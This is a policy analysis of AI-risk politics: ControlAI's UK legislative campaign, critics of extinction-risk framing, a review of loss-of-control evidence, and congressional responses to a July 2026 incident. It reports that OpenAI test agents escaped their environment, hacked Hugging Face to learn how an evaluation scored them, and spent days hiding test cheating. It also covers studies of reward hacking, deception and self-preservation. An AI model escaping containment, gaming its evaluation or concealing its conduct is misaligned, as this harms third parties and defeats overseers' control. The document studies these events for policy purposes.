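Some legislators hesitated even after a briefing. The first MPs and staffers to see the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction," and the earliest signatories could not point to colleagues who had already signed. Legislators also needed an argument they could repeat to constituents in their own words. One interrupted a briefing to ask what a single parliamentarian could do about the problem. Others were defeatist because governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+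 Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), reports that progress became much easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, because supporters began to introduce their colleagues. Even by ControlAI's own account, then, political risk and a lack of anything useful to do were obstacles as well as ignorance.

### From signatures to formal action

By May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) gives the fullest later figures. Both lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

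| Step in the UK | Number | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, by May 2026 | 160 or more | 9% of all legislators |
| Signed after a meeting | About 78 | 48.5% of those briefed |
| All signatories | 125 | 7% of all legislators |
| Public declarations about superintelligence after a briefing, by April 2026 | 21 | At most 13% of those briefed |
| MPs who co-sponsored an amendment on emergency shutdowns | 11 | At most 24% of the MPs who had signed |
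| Laws | 0 | 0% |

The figure of 78 is 48.5% of 160, rounded, which implies that more than a third of the signatories signed without being persuaded by a briefing. Some replied to an email, and others had made up their minds before the meeting. The success rate also rose. If about 23 of the first 70 people signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or roughly 60%. The pitch may have improved, but supporters were also introducing colleagues who were probably already sympathetic.

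Formal action began about a year into the campaign, in December 2025, when some MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence during debates. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026, one about an international moratorium, and peers repeatedly asked ministers whether they would consider a prohibition. In March, with ControlAI's help, Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

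ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months, and parliamentary committees held several hearings at which ControlAI's staff and other campaigners testified. In the United States, ControlAI has briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, but it isn't clear that the briefings influenced him.

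### Was ignorance the obstacle?

The campaign shows that many legislators had not heard the case for worrying about extinction, and that a fair number will sign a warning once they have. People in politics had told ControlAI this was impossible, so the result has some value. But the campaign is much weaker evidence that ignorance explains why governments haven't acted.

Nine in ten legislators never had a briefing, and those who spent 45 minutes hearing about AI risk were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. The campaign also had no comparison group. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress were raising interest over the same period. lgonza replies that only British parliamentarians have made such strong statements about extinction, so ControlAI must have been the main cause. But Britain also hosted the Bletchley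 summit and set up the first government institute for testing frontier models, so its legislators may have been easier to persuade than those elsewhere.

Signing carried little political risk. lgonza rates the request as demanding because the issue was new and controversial, which is fair for the sentence on national security. However, the sentence on extinction only reports what other people have said, and the request for regulation only asks the government to keep a promise. Labour members could sign without contradicting their party's policy, and opposition members could embarrass the government without giving anything up.

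The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest, at about 94 signatories a year. The comparison favours ControlAI because this figure includes peers and devolved legislators. The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so ControlAI recruited roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has also averaged about 35 MPs a year, though on a much more familiar issue.

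Ministers are the hardest case for ControlAI's theory. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said publicly in February 2025 that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic." ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. Neither led to a bill, so something other than ignorance must have been in the way at the top of government. Lobbying is one possible obstacle. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Ministers have legitimate reasons to meet companies, but Olson's theory would predict this imbalance.

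A better test would randomize the order of briefings. Suppose that 160 legislators agree to meet, and ControlAI briefs a random half of them now and the rest six months later. Before the second half are briefed, an independent researcher searches the parliamentary record for what each group has said, asked and voted for. If 2% of the waiting group and 20% of the briefed group had raised superintelligence, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A third group could hear an equally polished briefing on another risk, such as engineered pandemics, to check whether legislators will support almost anything that a friendly expert explains well. Legislators talk to one another, which would blur the difference between the groups, and the results would not apply to those who refuse to meet. The experiment would still be far more informative than a list of signatories, especially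 if it tracked politically risky actions such as voting against one's own party.

### Objections to a ban

Some readers who share ControlAI's fears think it has misdiagnosed the politics. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that the plan treats a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding. Miotti and colleagues answer that extinction would kill everyone, including the rich and powerful, so almost nobody who understands the risk has an interest in taking it. This argument works only for people who think the risk is substantial. A company or government that puts it at one in a thousand could understand the argument and still prefer to build the technology. Miotti and colleagues also admit that a ban would significantly slow general-purpose AI, sacrifice economic and military advantages, and require expensive inducements or pressure to get reluctant countries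 to join.

A British ban would also do little by itself, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. ControlAI responds that Britain should help start a coalition of countries strong enough to negotiate and enforce an international ban. García Martínez, who posts on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), answered the objection that China would race ahead by saying that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. That may be right, but it doesn't explain how to get China to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a more serious attempt at the problem. Its proposed agreement would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

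Another difficulty is where to set the limit, since nobody has built a superintelligence and regulators would have to stop developers before they did. In the same LessWrong discussion, García Martínez proposed licenses for training any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and for cloud providers with capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second. A provider at the second threshold would need just over three years to train a model at the first, so the rules would cover companies well before they could train such a model quickly. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The regulator could also prohibit particular behavior, such as an AI system improving itself.

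ControlAI's leaders put their chance of securing an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* noticed a footnote saying that these odds are mostly based on "gut feeling." Donors should therefore treat them as a statement of confidence rather than an evidence-based forecast. The case for trying anyway is that waiting could be worse. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

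### Britain's promised AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Kyle also pledged to give the government's AI institute a basis in law. When ControlAI's supporters passed 100 in December 2025, the government had still not introduced a bill and maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported concern that industry lobbying and American pressure were making ministers too cautious.

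Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, goes well beyond the manifesto. It would ban the development of superintelligence, restrict the technologies that lead to it, and have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). But it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

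Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because the lawmakers explicitly asked for one. But it came less than two months after the Hugging Face breach, so that support can't be credited to the briefings alone. In Kingdon's terms, ControlAI had a proposal ready when a problem made news.

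The government did say that it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* (2026). The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a statutory system of oversight on September 14. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced the law it promised in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute still needs developers' cooperation to test their models before release.

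## The objection that catastrophic AI risk gets too much attention

ControlAI thinks legislators hear too little about extinction, while many critics of the AI industry think they hear too much. Some say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, or that it mainly helps the companies that build AI. Others think ordinary regulation can handle AI, or that the evidence for loss of control is too weak to base priorities on. These critics also disagree with one another. For example, Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the main argument of two other prominent skeptics, that AI is a normal technology.

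### Present harms and the competition for attention

The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots." Within days, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the ongoing harms. It listed these harms as worker exploitation and "massive data theft," the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It called for laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products produce.

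They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the AI system seem responsible for what it does, when the responsibility belongs to the people who built it. This would be a problem even if governments had unlimited time. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have."

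Similar views soon appeared in more established places. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that wealthy countries' focus on extinction encourages investment in the digital economy while poorer countries bear the costs.

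The argument depends on two premises: that attention is limited, and that time spent on extinction risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. The research on legislatures supports the first. The second is less certain, because the time might have gone to chip factories or farm subsidies. Worry about one AI risk could even increase interest in the others, as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues.

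### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The main test of the argument is a set of three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

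Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. Compared with the control group, people who read the existential headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted them, their ratings of present harms should have fallen:

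| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
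| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and some would look significant by luck. Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one is statistically significant.

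The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June figures give a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect on perceived impact, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely under the June conditions. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

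The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of them. More importantly, participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes was appropriately careful in the University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better reading, that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise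 and regulators' attention.

The public may also pay too little attention to extinction risk for it to displace other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

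### What legislators, funders and courts have done

The evidence about institutions consists mostly of counts with nothing to compare them to, but it does not suggest that present harms have gone unnoticed. In the first half of 2025, 38 American states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and most dealt with current uses of AI. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It has passed nothing comparable on loss of control of AI. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works to train generative AI.

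Funding for work on present harms also grew while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. In November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Safety research competes for money mostly with work that makes AI more capable, which receives orders of magnitude more funding, according to Uuk and colleagues.

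Catastrophic risk is more likely to displace other AI concerns in news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But showing displacement would also require an estimate of how many stories about bias or surveillance editors would otherwise have run.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the critics' best example. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it explicitly prioritized some harms over others, announcing that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, those serious risks included crime and cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

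The AI summits are evidence against this objection. If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention when the talk stopped. Instead, apart from a promise in Paris to study AI's effects on work, governments turned to investment and access. Hopes for economic growth appear to have drawn their attention away from both catastrophic risks and present harms.

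None of this shows how many laws or grants would have addressed present harms without the warnings about extinction. A better test would track the same committees and foundations over time to check whether each new hearing or grant on catastrophic risk replaced one on present harms.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

More than 350 people, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed the extinction statement, which Goudarzi (2023) called "yet another warning" from the industry. Critics say such warnings help the companies by advertising their products, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and by making its builders look like the only people able to control it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it.

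The second is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to restrain. Suppose a license to develop advanced AI costs $20 million a year, including audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The larger company might gain more from losing its small rivals than it pays for the license.

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) applies this kind of suspicion to the July breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident," and Klonick thinks such self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A company may well be less embarrassed to have built something too clever to contain than to have neglected basic security. Butterick, who represents plaintiffs in eight of the copyright cases, accepts that AI systems are already breaking out of their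 containers, but he thinks stories about rogue AI express fear without leading to realistic policy.

A warning can be true even if it is also profitable, and many of the people giving this one don't run AI companies. Company leaders did sign a one-sentence statement that called for no specific action, but the Future of Life Institute named no head of a leading AI company when it announced its call to prohibit superintelligence. The theory that these warnings are advertising therefore explains the vague statement better than the campaign for a ban.

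Regulatory capture depends on how legislators write the rules. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set its general threshold for reporting on a model so high that no small company could afford to reach it. Rules against present harms can also favor large companies, since documenting training data costs a start-up a larger share of its revenue.

Companies that oppose strict rules have interests of their own. Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient. In The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, Delangue called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down a model. Hugging Face distributes models that anyone can download, and strict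 licensing would threaten that business. This interest is a reason to check Delangue's argument, but he may still be right, since his interest is not evidence of how large the risk is.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI needs exceptional treatment. Their main statement is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025. "Normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. Their argument runs as follows:

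1. A new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products and other organizations reorganize their work around them.
2. Each of these stages is slow, so the large economic and social effects will take decades.
3. During that time, people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.
4. Drastic policies designed for a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by increasing inequality.
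5. Governments should therefore try to reduce uncertainty and to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that this is not an argument against laws on current problems such as deepfakes or job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. The forecast is therefore of limited use in judging catastrophic risk, because someone can accept it and still worry about the worst few percent of outcomes.

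*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, opposes extraordinary interventions. It considers an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. It argues that limits on who may have advanced AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, because rivals catch up quickly and don't need a scarce material like enriched uranium. It favors paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

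Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the essay that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not need to reorganize a company before using a new model. They also call governments' work on resilience "underwhelming," and saw no concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, which both sides support. They therefore also argue that governments are neglecting AI policy, though they have different policies in mind.

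Their opponents dispute the forecast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, or that governments can safely set aside risks they consider speculative. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it. But it is one of the main things AGI governance is supposed to prepare for, so the condition leaves much of the disagreement unresolved.

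Slow adoption gives society time only if the harm comes from products in use. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations while the company was still testing them. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) note that the models involved had not been released. They also cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

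In September, the two skeptics, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), published corrections to their own view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an "urgent need" for technical and policy measures to prevent loss-of-control incidents, and want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do.

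They still disagree with much of the safety community about the remedy. They would prioritize control over alignment when spending additional money. Control restricts and monitors an agent whatever its goals, while alignment tries to give it the right goals. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They also think the incidents support their view that dangers appear gradually, because the agents misbehaved while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators can study only the agents they catch, so known cases will tend to involve agents that hide badly.

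### How good the evidence for loss of control is

The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues is the most systematic check on whether the laboratory evidence justifies the alarm. They listed eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, then chose 19 studies of these properties, favoring influential ones. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

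Three authors separately scored each assessment on whether the experiment measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A failing score on any question made the evidence "speculative." Mostly middling scores made a property "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction of the results, and mostly good scores would have made it "highly" plausible or implausible. The authors then checked how stricter or more lenient scoring would change the verdicts.

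| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
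| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is being tested) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

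Sixteen of the 25 assessments came out as weakly plausible and none as highly plausible. Under strict scoring, deception is the only property that remains weakly plausible. The most common weakness was a lack of realism. In one study of 16 models, for example, the scenario made a harmful act the AI's only way to preserve its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. In another study, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at went on to rewrite their own scoring, and further training did not stop them. But they did so less than 1% of the time, after training designed to encourage cheating.

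The review's focus on influential studies probably favors striking results, since experiments that find nothing get less attention. All three scorers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Both factors would tend to make the evidence look stronger, so the review's modest verdict is more credible. However, the review leaves out the gradual loss of control that could occur if people delegated more and more decisions to AI, and it does not model how the eight properties might combine.

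Uuk and colleagues reply to the skeptics that some evidence may never be available before an accident, because responsible researchers can't release a replicating AI onto the internet to test it. That is true, but the same argument could be used to excuse any amount of missing evidence. The review avoids this problem by letting results count against a property, as they did for situational awareness.

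The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so its verdict does not account for the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face breach had some of the realism the experiments lacked, because the agents attacked a real company that was not part of any experiment. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents did so to find out how an evaluation was grading them. That motive makes the breach strong evidence of agency and of something close to reward hacking, but much weaker evidence of self-preservation or replication. The review cites a scale that runs from "deviation," which is minor and easy to stop, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and lasting, and the breach was much closer to deviation.

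### What remains of the objection

After 2026, it is hard to argue that loss of control is too speculative for governments to spend time on, and two of the best-known skeptics no longer argue this. The evidence is still too limited to show that a catastrophe is likely, which mainly weakens the case for halting AI development. The normal-technology argument also remains a serious case for strengthening hospitals, power grids and laboratories before restricting who may build AI.

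The claim that the public can worry about only one kind of AI harm has little support. It is still unclear whether governments and foundations can attend to several at once, and the decision about Britain's institute shows that governments do sometimes choose between them. Suspicion of the companies is most useful when a particular bill is under consideration, because anyone can then work out who would pay for it and who would be exempt.

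Critics and campaigners now share some demands, including transparency and independent audits. As of early December 2026, Congress has not required either from frontier developers.

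## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the response of lawmakers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The breach was a useful test of the view that governments need a shock before they act. It had an identifiable victim and a famous company that admitted responsibility, and members of Congress were already drafting bills on advanced AI when it happened. Lawmakers did not forget it, even though it killed nobody. By December 4, a Senate inquiry, a hearing and a lawsuit had followed, the White House had announced a voluntary agreement, and members of Congress had written stronger bills. But Congress had passed no law that binds a frontier developer.

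### The first 136 days

*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) dates OpenAI's admission to Tuesday, July 21, about a week after Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin had attacked it. The day counts in the table start from the date of the admission.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 0 | OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the attack |
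| July 23 | 2 | Rep. Jay Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, most of it drafted earlier |
| August 26 | 36 | Outside investigators publish a report on the breach |
| September 9 | 50 | Sen. Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| September 29 | 70 | A nonprofit sues OpenAI; six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| September 30 | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing |
| Mid-October | About 85 | The European Commission has reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
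| November 3 | 105 | Midterm elections |
| November 19 | 121 | Three House members publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| December 3 | 135 | Sen. Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |
| December 4 | 136 | Three federal proposals are on the table, and none is law |

Whether 136 days is slow depends on the comparison. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took 69 days to put airport screening under federal control. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, Congress took 512 days to pass the Oil Pollution Act. Measured against the Oil Pollution Act, Congress still has more than a year, so the lack of a law in December 2026 is only weak evidence that the breach failed as a focusing event. The reasons for the bills' delay are more informative.

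### Why attention peaked in September

Some people in Washington reacted at once. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described renewed calls for regulation the day after OpenAI's admission. But much of what Congress did in July had other causes. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the admission, yet it grew out of a draft from June. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, which left less than a day to respond to the news. Basumallik and colleagues recount that the earlier announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to join Obernolte, a California Republican.

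In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors.

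By mid-September, the public had more evidence about the breach. In July it had little more than short blog posts from the two companies. In late August, OpenAI released a technical report, and outside investigators published their own. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited "new, disturbing evidence" when he opened his inquiry.

In the week of September 7, Jacob Coxon quit a research job at Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley cited both these warnings and the breach in his letter to OpenAI.

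Third, Congress usually spends August away from Washington, so late July is one of the worst times of year to get a response from it. Members who wanted to hold a hearing or find co-sponsors mostly had to wait until September.

It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the insiders' warnings look like the immediate trigger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees went public, and thinks the warnings also revived older bills. Senator Schiff's September 13 call for action, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), opened by citing that week's "news and warnings". Warnings alone had done much less before, since far fewer bills followed the extinction statement of 2023. The breach probably made the new warnings more believable, and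 may have been one reason the employees spoke up.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such agents could do. They asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025 to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was also promoting an existing bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would require companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. The breach gave these lawmakers a new argument for bills they had already proposed, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

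Not all of the new activity was about safety. Solender also describes an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which wants a federal framework and a bigger role for those businesses in shaping it.

### The Senate inquiry and hearing

Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In a letter of September 9, he accused OpenAI of withholding important details and recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior, and he gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach a warning for the whole industry and said the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report.

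Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the lawsuit, which claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorized computer access. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit." If the case goes ahead, a judge may have to decide whether a company breaks such a law when its software does something nobody told it to do.

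This was also the main legal problem at the next day's hearing, which Liu (2026) covered in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that criminal laws traditionally require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to autonomous systems. Negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might apply, but Ohm expected years of confusing court decisions. He urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, which Hawley summarized as "if you break it, you pay for it," a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

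Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to appear, according to Hawley. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on their tests. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents. His concern supports mandatory reporting, and is also a reason to be cautious about claims that incidents are becoming more or less common.

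Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent evaluators to check models throughout development. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots." Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was concerned about basic security at utilities. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords on a water utility's network. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. His concern is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for strengthening vulnerable systems first, which Congress could act on without settling any argument about superintelligence.

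The hearing put testimony about AI agents on the official record, and members of both parties took the subject seriously. But a subcommittee on disaster management can't bring a bill to the floor. Three of the five witnesses Liu names lead organizations devoted to AI risk, so the senators heard more about the danger than about the drawbacks of regulating AI.

### The voluntary accord and the administration's case against new rules

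The day before the hearing, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The companies each promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it.

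These steps are sensible, and the board committees would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance after an accident. But the companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other." Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they can't inspect one another's unreleased models.

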